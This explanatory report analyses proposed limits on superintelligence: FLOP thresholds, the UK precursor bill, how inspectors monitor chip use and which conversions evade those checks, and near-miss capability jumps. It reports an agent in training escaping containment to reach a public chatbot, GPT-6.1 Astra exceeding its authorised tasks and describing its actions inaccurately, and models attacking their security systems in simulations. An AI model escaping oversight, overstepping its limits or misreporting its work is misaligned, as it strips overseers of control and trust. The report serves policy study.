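Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they write that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A numerical cap also leaves governments less to argue about. Scher and colleagues cite a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

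The lower limit on post-training deals with models that already exist. Any further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. No government could recall all those copies, so the agreement would let people keep using them and would ban only large modifications.

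The post-training limit is the closest the agreement comes to a rule on convertible systems. The hypothetical laboratory's three-week run takes about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, seven times that limit. On 1,000 chips, the run would pass 10²² FLOP in about seven hours and 10²³ on the third day. An inspector could establish the violation by multiplication, without knowing whether the finished model would have been superintelligent.

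Requiring approval in advance also changes the timing condition. Before a run above 10²² FLOP, the developer must provide its code, an estimate of the computation and supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The authority can take as long as it needs to decide, because an honest developer waits for the answer. If a developer starts without approval, officials only have to notice that its chips are training, and they can skip most of the deliberation.

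*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same limits but lets a developer go ahead if the international agency doesn't respond within 30 days. The agency can extend that period, but an overworked agency could miss the deadline and so allow a dangerous run. Under the other draft, a dispute between the United States and China could delay harmless research indefinitely.

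Under both drafts, if a developer exceeds the limits without authorisation, its work "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This deeming rule applies to the developer's conduct, not to the model it holds. A developer can avoid the presumption by getting authorisation first or by staying below the limits.

Neither draft explains whether a developer could rebut the presumption, for example by showing that its run had produced a weather model. The consequences for governments would at first be diplomatic. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of the agreement, a country would have five days to answer an inquiry, and a confirmed violation could lead to extra monitoring or sanctions. A national law with prison terms should allow a rebuttal. Otherwise, a researcher who had only miscounted her FLOP could go to prison.

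The training article in each draft limits each run separately and has no rule for adding up successive runs on one model, so a developer could claim that it had completed many small runs rather than one large one. Counting all of a model's later training together would remove that argument.

### What 16 chips can do

A limit on FLOP is hard to enforce if people can own enough chips to exceed it unobserved. The agreement would therefore require any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents to be at a declared site under continuous monitoring. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of an Nvidia H100 chip, which performs up to 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second with 16-bit numbers. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast enough links between them or work together on one task. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to the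 one at a well-funded university laboratory.

Chips in a real training run spend part of their time waiting for data, so they never reach their maximum speed. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s perform

16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

They reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days. Scher and colleagues give 7.3 days because they assume 50 per cent utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast. Using 8-bit numbers gives developers no legal advantage, since the agreement counts each 8-bit operation in full.

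| Limit | 16-bit numbers, 40% utilisation | 8-bit numbers, 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (approval required) | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10²³ FLOP (post-training ban) | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (general ban) | 5 years | 2 years |

Scher and colleagues conclude that unmonitored chips could be used to reach the lowest compute limit but would be impractical for reaching the highest. The limits are therefore a good defence against secret training of a large new model but a weaker one against conversion, because the owner of an existing model could exceed the post-training limit in ten weeks to six months on 16 undeclared chips. The same chips would need about three and a half years to complete the three-week run, so the agreement would prevent that conversion much more reliably than a smaller one.

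Scher and colleagues accept that the limit may have to drop to eight chips, which would double all these times. One reason they didn't choose a lower figure is that small clusters are hard to find. They think a data centre with 100,000 chips would be easy to locate and one with 10,000 probably would be too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. The three-week laboratory needs 1,000 chips, and if it kept them at a secret site, the authority might not find them in time.

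### Thresholds in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The count includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data before release. The developer has to notify the European Commission and can try to show that its model is not especially risky. If it fails, it must test the model, reduce serious risks and protect the weights, but it can still sell the model.

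The Commission's 2025 guidelines also cover companies that modify somebody else's model. As a rough guide, such a company takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training.

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so a company can't stay under the threshold by dividing its work into stages. The MIRI agreement has no such rule. The California law mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and test results and to report serious incidents.

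If the three-week laboratory's model was the size of the earlier 70-billion-weight example, neither law would have covered it on the basis of computation. The original training took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the conversion would bring the total to about 7 × 10²⁴, which is below the European threshold and 7 per cent of the Californian one. If another company had downloaded the weights and converted the model, its run would have used about a ninth of the computation of the original training, far less than a third.

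The European fraction is suitable for deciding who should document a modified model, but it would be a poor test of convertibility, since fine-tuning with less than 1 per cent of the original computation can produce large gains. A fraction also allows bigger modifications to bigger models. A company could add 10²⁵ FLOP to a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and stay well under a third, although the addition alone would be 100 times the MIRI agreement's post-training limit.

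### The British bill's precursors

The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill restricts "precursors", meaning the resources, abilities and research aims that lead towards superintelligence. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft text behind it, defines superintelligence without mentioning human intelligence. A system qualifies if it can seriously damage the country's security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Pinsent Masons quotes almost the same words from the bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced.

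This definition is narrower than the American ones in some respects and broader in others. It would exclude a machine that outperformed every scientist but posed no threat to the state, and it might include a program that was good only at hacking if the program could disable the army's communications.

Section 4 of the draft covers precursor resources, which are measurable inputs essential to building superintelligence. The home secretary would have to list the capacity of AI chips and could add other resources later.

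Section 5 covers precursor skills, abilities whose improvement suggests that a system is getting closer to superintelligence. The draft names four:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts
- obtaining money or credit to acquire resources
- developing dangerous technology, such as biological weapons or armed robots

A system has one of these skills only if it can use the skill independently. A person who merely supplies a password or follows the system's directions doesn't count as controlling it. The manipulation clause excludes persuading people to express opinions or do other things that human rights law protects.

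Section 6 covers precursor accelerants, which are research aims that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. The only example the draft names is automated AI research, in which systems with "material autonomy" carry out much of the work. A system has material autonomy if it influences the aims or methods of the research and no person has approved them before each important stage.

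That condition would be easy to satisfy without careful review. A manager could approve 100 research plans in an eight-hour day by spending less than five minutes on each. Inspectors would need to check how carefully she reviewed the plans as well as whether she signed them.

The draft's list of four skills could also miss more important advances. A new way of learning from little experience might bring a model much closer to superintelligence without immediately making it better at hacking. Section 13 partly deals with this by requiring developers to identify other abilities that could carry over to the listed skills. But general reasoning carries over to nearly everything, so a strict official could treat almost any improvement to a language model as suspect.

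### Offences, recklessness and current status

Section 7 of the ControlAI draft makes it a crime to work intentionally or recklessly on developing superintelligence. Work designed to facilitate development includes trying to materially improve a precursor skill. Section 14 separately criminalises intentional work on accelerants. Individuals would face up to life imprisonment in each case. A company would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

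Under section 8, recklessness requires that a person's activities created a substantial risk of developing or facilitating superintelligence. The person must also have failed to consider that risk properly, or gone ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, skills and resources would not have done so. A substantial risk is presumed if the activities materially improved a precursor skill or had a material connection with one. Breaking the official safety precautions of the time can also establish recklessness, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

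This test gives companies less reason to avoid learning how close their models are to superintelligence. Under the American meaning of recklessness, the three-week laboratory's rival could plead that it had run no experiments and knew of no danger. A British prosecutor could argue that a competent laboratory with the same staff and chips would have investigated. The rival would still have some defence, because the court must assume that the reasonable person knows no more than the accused.

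Sobel presented the bill on 8 September 2026. The same day, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government opposed the bill but was exploring narrower measures against threats to national security. Parliament scheduled the second reading, the first full debate, for 13 November, according to Mondaq.

In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham calls instead for international agreement on four guardrails, none of which is a prohibition. They concern human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and public benefit. He wants the G20 countries to adopt them as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027.

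### Improving a model and owning one

The ControlAI draft has no clause on systems that someone could easily modify to become superintelligent. Its main offences apply to work on AI, or to deploying and operating a finished superintelligence, so simply owning a model that could be converted into one is not a crime.

This avoids several problems with the American wording. If a stranger publishes a training method that makes a stored model convertible, the model's owner commits no offence, because the owner hasn't done anything. A prosecutor doesn't have to find the modification that would convert the model, because she can compare its hacking scores before and after the work. The draft also handles scaffolds better than a FLOP limit does, because it regulates AI "systems" and their skills. A developer who makes an agent much better at breaking into computers by rewriting its software has probably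 improved a precursor skill, even if the weights don't change.

Under the draft, a dangerous model can remain legal until somebody trains or modifies it further. Suppose a company stops training one day short of superintelligence and stores the weights securely. Prosecutors might be able to charge the company over the training that produced the checkpoint, but there would be no clear offence if that training took place abroad or before the law took effect. The draft gives ministers emergency powers that could cover the checkpoint, but adding an "easily modified" clause would cover it automatically.

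ControlAI's leaders distinguish sharply between superintelligence and its precursors. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour support national bans on superintelligence but warn the United States against banning precursors on its own, because chips and present AI systems have military, scientific and economic uses. They would restrict precursors through international agreements that take effect once enough countries have joined. The British draft doesn't ban chips, but it would ban automated AI research and deliberate improvements in precursor skills without waiting for other countries. Its supporters can reply that these activities are closer to superintelligence than a data centre is, but British companies would still be restricted before companies in other countries.

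### Checking how chips are used

An inspector in a data centre needs to know whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions with an existing one. Scher and colleagues list several ways to find out, including cameras, power and network traffic measurements, devices in the chips and reruns of declared work.

Power use can reveal that a site's chips are being used more than their owner reports. Suppose a laboratory reports that 200 of its 1,000 chips are serving customers and the rest are idle. An H100 can draw about 700 watts at full load, so if the other 800 are training a model, the site will use roughly half a megawatt more than the report implies. A power meter can't show what the chips are calculating, but inspectors can use its readings to decide where to look.

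Network traffic helps distinguish training from ordinary use. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Chips that train it together in the usual way repeatedly exchange adjustments of about that size. Over a link of 25 gigabits per second, the agreement's threshold for a networked cluster, one exchange takes about 45 seconds, and a large run needs many thousands of them. A written answer to a customer is only a few kilobytes. An authority could therefore limit the speed of the links between groups of chips, which would make large training runs very slow without much effect on customers.

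Reruns test whether the owner has described the work honestly. The owner records the code, the data and regular checkpoints, and inspectors repeat randomly chosen segments and check whether the results match. If 5 per cent of the segments in a long record are false, checking 60 random segments gives a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one false segment. In a record with 1,000 segments, this takes 6 per cent of the original computation. A rerun can only verify work that the owner declared, so inspectors also have to confirm that the declared work accounts for all the chips and all their time.

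These methods are less reliable for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time attempting problems, which looks like ordinary use, and the chips may exchange updates to the model less often. New methods of training across distant sites could also make a limit on link speeds less effective, which is one reason the agreement would restrict research on those methods.

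Devices built into chips might eventually let inspectors monitor the chips remotely. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that designs able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop, and a year later they knew of no significant progress. Until such devices work, Scher and colleagues want inspectors on site, and any chips that inspectors can't verify would have to be switched off.

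The agreement would allow less intrusive checks at military and intelligence sites. Governments would probably insist on this, but it would benefit the organisations most able to run a secret conversion. The authority could compensate by requiring those sites to use slow links or by limiting how many chips they hold.

### What inspectors could and couldn't find

Under section 12 of the ControlAI draft, designated suppliers of AI chips or cloud computing would record each customer's identity, the capacity it received and, as far as they knew, what it was for. They would also send the government regular returns naming their largest customers. A laboratory that suddenly rented 1,000 more chips would stand out in these records, but perhaps too late. If suppliers filed at the end of each month, a three-week run that started on the first would finish before the return arrived. A company that uses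 its own chips would have no outside customer to record, but its returns would still show its total capacity.

Section 25 provides for challenge inspections. Officials could enter business premises if a company was subject to the monitoring rules, or if they had reasonable grounds to suspect that a development offence had happened, was under way or was about to happen. They could copy records, question staff and test any AI system. They could also stop the company from watching the tests or keeping a copy of the questions, which would make it harder to train the next model to pass. Obstructing the officials would carry up to two years in prison.

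Because of the word "about", officials could inspect the three-week laboratory over the weekend if an employee told them on Friday that the run would begin on Monday. They couldn't enter a private home, though, and an engineer can write a scaffold there.

The table shows roughly what each check could reveal about different ways of improving a model.

| Change | Chip and cloud records | Monitoring at declared sites | Tests of the model |
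|---|---|---|---|
| Large training run | Likely to show it, perhaps late | Likely to show it early | Show gains once they appear |
| Small fine-tuning run | Unlikely to show it | May show it | May show gains |
| Better scaffold | Almost no trace | Little trace | Show gains only if inspectors have the scaffold |
| More copies or longer reasoning | Show heavy use, but not why | Show heavy use, but not why | Show gains if inspectors can afford similar computation |
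| Copying the weights | Almost no trace | May show a large transfer | No trace |

The checks work best on conversions that take a lot of computation, and worst when a few people find a better way to use an existing model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verifying that nobody is training a new model is much easier than verifying that an old one isn't doing dangerous work. They thought this was tolerable in August 2025 because it wasn't obvious that the models of the time could speed up the creation of superintelligence. That judgement is much harder to accept now that companies rely on agents for much of their programming.

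An authority has to rely more on monitoring people to detect conversions that leave little trace on chips. The agreement would have inspectors interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably a few hundred are essential to frontier development. Officials could keep in touch with a group of that size, but someone outside it might write a new scaffold, since millions of people have the basic skills to do so.

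### When the rules cover the wrong work

A FLOP limit can ban models that are not close to outperforming humans at nearly everything. ESM3, which designs proteins, took slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train in 2024, so the agreement would prohibit a similar project unless it received an exemption. A protein model may still need safeguards of its own. The agreement allows exemptions for medicine, self-driving cars and other uses that officials consider safe. Researchers would then depend on those officials working quickly and on neither the United States nor China using its veto.

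The limit also becomes weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues also assume that training becomes three times as efficient each year. At that rate, the three-week laboratory's run would shrink from 7 × 10²³ FLOP to about 8 × 10²² in two years, which is under the post-training limit. After four years it would take 9 × 10²¹, and the laboratory wouldn't need approval. A single discovery could also reduce the compute needed without warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, made training about seven times as efficient, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

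Leahy and Alfour make a similar objection to banning new data centres. They argue that companies would put the money into better algorithms instead and run stronger models on the chips they already had. A FLOP limit would create the same incentive. Leahy and Alfour report that OpenAI may have spent about $43,000 training GPT-2, an early language model released in 2019, and that training an equivalent now costs about $73. Cheaper and faster chips must account for some of that fall.

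An authority could respond by lowering its limits, and the agreement lets its director-general do so immediately for 30 days if waiting would be dangerous. But if methods improved threefold each year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and fewer than two chips after two years. Inspectors would soon be looking for equipment that hobbyists own. Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring consumer computers is practical and consider it morally undesirable.

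They propose to slow the improvement itself. Their agreement would restrict research on more efficient training and better AI chips, and would ban countries from funding, teaching or publishing the most dangerous kinds. Training runs that need approval could use only techniques on an official list. This answers the objection, but it requires controlling ideas as well as machines, and a useful idea is much easier to hide than 1,000 chips. A country that enforced only the limits on chips would probably delay a conversion by a few years but not prevent it.

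Precursor lists have the opposite problem, because they cover ordinary work from the beginning. Security companies train AI systems to break into their clients' networks, with permission, so that the clients can fix the weaknesses. A system that gets better at this also gets better at breaking in without permission. Under section 7 of the ControlAI draft, deliberately producing a material improvement in that skill counts as facilitating superintelligence. The company's good intentions would not be a defense. A developer of trading software or military drones could have the same problem if its system worked without meaningful human direction.

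The draft bill might prohibit some of the testing needed to enforce a ban. Testers often fine-tune a model on hacking problems to find out how capable it could become, which deliberately improves a precursor skill. The bill also binds the government, so this prohibition could apply to the AI Security Institute as well as to private companies. Inspectors have the power to "operate, test and interact with" a system, but that may not include training it.

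Sobel could fix this while keeping the list. The bill could let approved laboratories improve a listed skill for defence or testing if they use isolated computers and delete the improved weights afterwards, as the chemical weapons treaty lets countries keep small quantities of nerve agents for protective research. Everyone else could be required to report a material improvement in a single skill and undergo an inspection. The life sentence would then apply only to people who intended to build a superintelligence or recklessly ignored a serious risk of doing so, and a security company that reported its work would have little reason to fear it.

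## What a near-miss capability jump is

A near-miss capability jump is an unexpected rise in a model's ability that brings it close to a prohibited level, or to a point where nobody can rule out that it has crossed that level. A model can be convertible for years without such a jump. The three-week laboratory's model is convertible but hasn't jumped, because its engineers forecast its progress. A routine upgrade that unexpectedly took it from far below the prohibited level to just under it would have been a near miss.

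### Four kinds of near miss

Suppose a law prohibits any model that scores 80 or more on a test of AI research ability, and inspectors run the test every three months. In January a model scores 50, and its developer forecasts 55 for April. Each April result in the table would be a near miss.

| Kind | April result |
|---|---|
| Just below the line | 78, give or take 1 point |
| Much faster rise than forecast | 66, give or take 1 point |
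| Crossing not ruled out | 76, give or take 6 points |
| False alarm | 79, until testers find that the training data contained many of the questions. On new questions the model scores 56 |

How close a score of 66 is to 80 depends on how fast the model is improving as well as on the 14-point gap. The model gained 16 points in three months, and at that rate it would gain the remaining 14 in about 80 days, before the inspectors return.

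Ruling out a crossing depends partly on the amount of testing. Suppose the line is a 50 per cent success rate, and a model succeeds at 45 per cent of the tasks it attempts. After 20 tasks, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 23 to 67 per cent, so the model may be over the line. Testers would need about 400 tasks to bring the upper end just below 50 per cent. The authority would then say the model was just below the line, although the model had not changed. More tasks would not correct for weak elicitation, which can make every result too low.

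In a false alarm, no real jump took place. The category is still useful because the authority can't know at first that an alarm is false, and has to treat it as genuine until it has better evidence. Causes include leaked test questions and cheating, which could account for the highest of METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. A change of harness between two tests can also look like a change in the model. Developers have little reason to announce false alarms, so the public record probably understates how often they happen.

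According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when the company's monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false positive. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Doubts about what a model can do usually take much longer to settle than doubts about what it is doing.

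### Accidents and expected crossings

The US Federal Aviation Administration counts a near mid-air collision when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other and could have collided, or when a pilot reports a danger of collision. A rule for AI could similarly count a near miss when a model falls within a numerical margin of the threshold or when its developer reports one, since engineers may notice something the official test doesn't measure. Drafters could also adopt the nuclear safety practice of rating events that hurt nobody by how many protections failed. A model just below the threshold is more worrying if its server is poorly guarded.

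The comparison is limited because investigators can usually reconstruct how close two aircraft came, but a developer may never learn how close a model was to a threshold. OpenAI acknowledged a related difficulty in a September statement quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It said that safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe, are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power because of "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

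An accident can happen without any change in capability. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot by using a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes the flaw as a misconfiguration. The incident shows that containment failed, but not that the model had suddenly become more capable. An accident can still reveal an ability that earlier tests missed, and may then be the first sign of a jump.

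A developer can also anticipate that a model will cross a capability threshold. In June 2025, as OpenAI's models approached its "High" threshold for biology, the company described the stronger safeguards and extra testing it was preparing. A crossing that the developer expected isn't a capability jump, though the model may be just as dangerous as one that crossed unexpectedly.

Some cases are harder to classify. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports that OpenAI's success rate in capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into practice systems to find hidden text, rose from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 76 per cent by November. That is a very fast rise, but it counts as a near miss only if it was much faster than OpenAI had forecast. The company then warned that future models could reach its High threshold for cybersecurity, so the crossing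 itself was no surprise when, in February 2026, it released the first model that it treated as High.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not predict it. For example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, and scores rose sharply only at 13 billion weights.

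Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method creates most of these jumps. If a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability *p*, it gets all *n* digits right with probability of about *pⁿ*. As *p* rises through 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the success rate on ten-digit answers rises from 0.1 per cent to 0.6, 3, 11 and 35 per cent. On a graph, the ability seems to arrive suddenly, although accuracy on each digit rose by the same amount at every step. When the researchers gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, its progress looked smooth. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit.

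This explanation accounts for many of the graphs, but it gives regulators little reassurance. Harm often depends on completing every step of a task, as in a break-in where a program that completes nine of the ten steps still doesn't get in.

Later research found some sudden gains that partial credit does not smooth out. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by their average error in predicting text in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. On several tests, models did no better than guessing until that error fell below a certain level, even when the scoring was continuous. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that fine-tuning on a task made the ability appear in weaker models than usual. This sometimes let them predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computation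 would have the ability without fine-tuning.

An authority could use the same method as an early warning, but only for the near future. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, they improve fourfold in about 15 months, even without any more chips. Developers still treat sudden gains as possible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

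### A steady index and a sudden score

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, has risen fairly steadily. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the index, scored GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. It estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games without instructions, rose much more abruptly. ARC Prize reported a best score of 0.50 per cent when it released the test in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, and Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September. OpenAI advertised 99.9 per cent, but that score came from a different harness. At Epoch's rate, the general index would have gained only about seven points in those six months.

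Part of the difference comes from averaging. If one score out of 40 rises by 62 points and the others rise by one point each, the average rises by about 2.5 points, so someone who followed only the average would see nothing unusual.

Steady progress can also produce a sudden rise on a single test. In the formula used earlier to detect sandbagging, the chance of success depends on the gap between a model's ability and a question's difficulty. If ability rises steadily, the score stays near zero, climbs quickly as ability passes the difficulty of the questions, and levels off near 100 per cent. The steady quantity is the logarithm of the odds of success,

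ln(P ÷ (1 − P)).

For the three ARC-AGI-3 scores, this gives about −5.3, −0.8 and 0.5. The value rose at a nearly constant rate, by about 1.1 a month between March and July and about 1.0 a month between July and September. In July, extending this trend to early September would have given a forecast of about 66 per cent, whereas extending the percentages themselves would have given about 40 per cent.

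Three scores from two companies' models are too few to establish a trend, and the test's scoring is more complicated than a success rate. In March there was only one score, so nobody could have calculated a slope. The example shows that a single ability can quickly exceed a legal limit while overall progress follows its usual trend. A definition of superintelligence that covers nearly all cognitive tasks is harder to meet this way, because many abilities would have to improve. But the last few abilities needed to meet it could improve within months.

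Scores on overall capability indices can also start rising faster. Anthropic keeps an internal capabilities index, separate from Epoch's public one. Opus 5 scored 162.1 on Anthropic's index, according to *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi's commentary on the model's system card. This put it on a trend line that began with the company's Mythos models, above the longer-term trend of its earlier models. A forecast based on the earlier trend would have been too low.

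OpenAI would base some thresholds partly on perplexity, and the first would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Perplexity may help forecast abilities if they do appear once prediction error falls below a certain level. However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Teaching a model to reason better could therefore cause a capability jump that its perplexity didn't show. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, which outsiders can't check.

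### Astra and the Critical threshold

No developer has reported a near miss with superintelligence. The documented cases concern much narrower thresholds that companies set for themselves. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model is High in one of these fields if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could create unprecedented ones. A model can be Critical in cybersecurity and still be worse than people at most other tasks.

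A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after it began to suspect that the model had reached this level.

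| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, and paused work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Described the evidence as preliminary, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run under new safety and security requirements |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold |
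| 3 September | Began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had reached its first conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains how the company resolved the doubt. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score can't show how far a model's ability exceeds the test's hardest questions, and OpenAI was also concerned that Astra might have seen some of the material in training.

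The company therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It built one attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system.

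The second test made it much less likely that leaked questions had caused a false alarm. The newly discovered flaws are even stronger evidence, because Astra could not have memorised them. It is less clear that the evidence fully meets the threshold, because the definition refers to "many" systems and the expert tests OpenAI describes covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI relied on its whole investigation rather than any single result.

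On 7 August, nobody could rule out that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold, and 25 days later the crossing was confirmed. Unless training in August made the decisive difference, OpenAI already had a Critical model on 7 August without knowing it. Under a ban on superintelligence, a company in the same position would have held an illegal system for those 25 days.

It is also uncertain whether the rise was unexpected, because OpenAI's statements don't include an earlier forecast to compare with the result. The company had to pause work that fell short of its new security rules, which suggests that the result came before it was fully prepared. However, another delay in August, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, was a response to the Hugging Face breach, which did not involve Astra.

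Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Astra's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities would remain limited to a small group of trusted testers, so the release did not mean that OpenAI had changed its mind about the model's ability. The threshold triggered stronger safeguards rather than a ban on release.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and novel weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with making known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with making new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

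Anthropic reached that decision largely by comparing Opus 5.5 with Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had judged to fall short of CB-2 three weeks earlier. The two models performed similarly, and Opus 5.5 did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. Those weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can stand in for scarce human experts. This reasoning is sound if the earlier judgement was right, but any error in that judgement would carry over to Opus 5.5.

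In June, Anthropic (2026) judged that Mythos 5, an earlier model in the series, did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this much less clear than for previous models. It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Mythos 5 is therefore a better candidate than Opus 5.5 for a model just below the threshold, or possibly over it. Opus 5.5 was also close, but its level was hardly surprising after Mythos 5.1, so it does not fit the definition of a near-miss jump very well.

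The wording of the CB-2 threshold had also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 once referred to helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new wording requires a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording sounds more demanding. A model that greatly helps a capable team might meet the old version and not the new one. Anyone who compares near misses over time needs to know which wording applied to each.

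Anthropic applied the same expanded biological safeguards to Opus 5.5 as to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which limits the harm from a mistaken judgement. It took a similar approach in 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), it released that model with those safeguards without waiting for proof that they were needed.

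The card also covers the ability to automate AI research, which is more closely connected with superintelligence. Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 far from able to replace its research staff, and saw no sustained doubling of its pace of development that it could attribute to AI. Outside tests were consistent with this, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR among the outside evaluators.

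### Why GPT-6.1 Astra was a different problem

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model went beyond its authorised tasks without asking and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. Mint reported that the problem was not simply that the model was more powerful. OpenAI later cited Astra in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) as an example of holding back a model when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards.

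On these accounts, GPT-6.1 was not a near-miss capability jump. OpenAI held it back because of how it behaved, and had released its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, even though that model had crossed the Critical threshold. A model's obedience can rise or fall independently of its capabilities.

Behaviour is also hard to measure. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests and Astra never did. But Mint reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, in its own simulations, found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a model that avoids one kind of attack may still carry out another.

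The two kinds of problem can still overlap. Mint reported that OpenAI had to weigh making GPT-6.1 more persistent on difficult tasks against keeping it within its instructions. A more persistent model will finish more long tasks, so a change in behaviour can raise its capability score even if it has learned no new skill.

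## What should happen after a near miss

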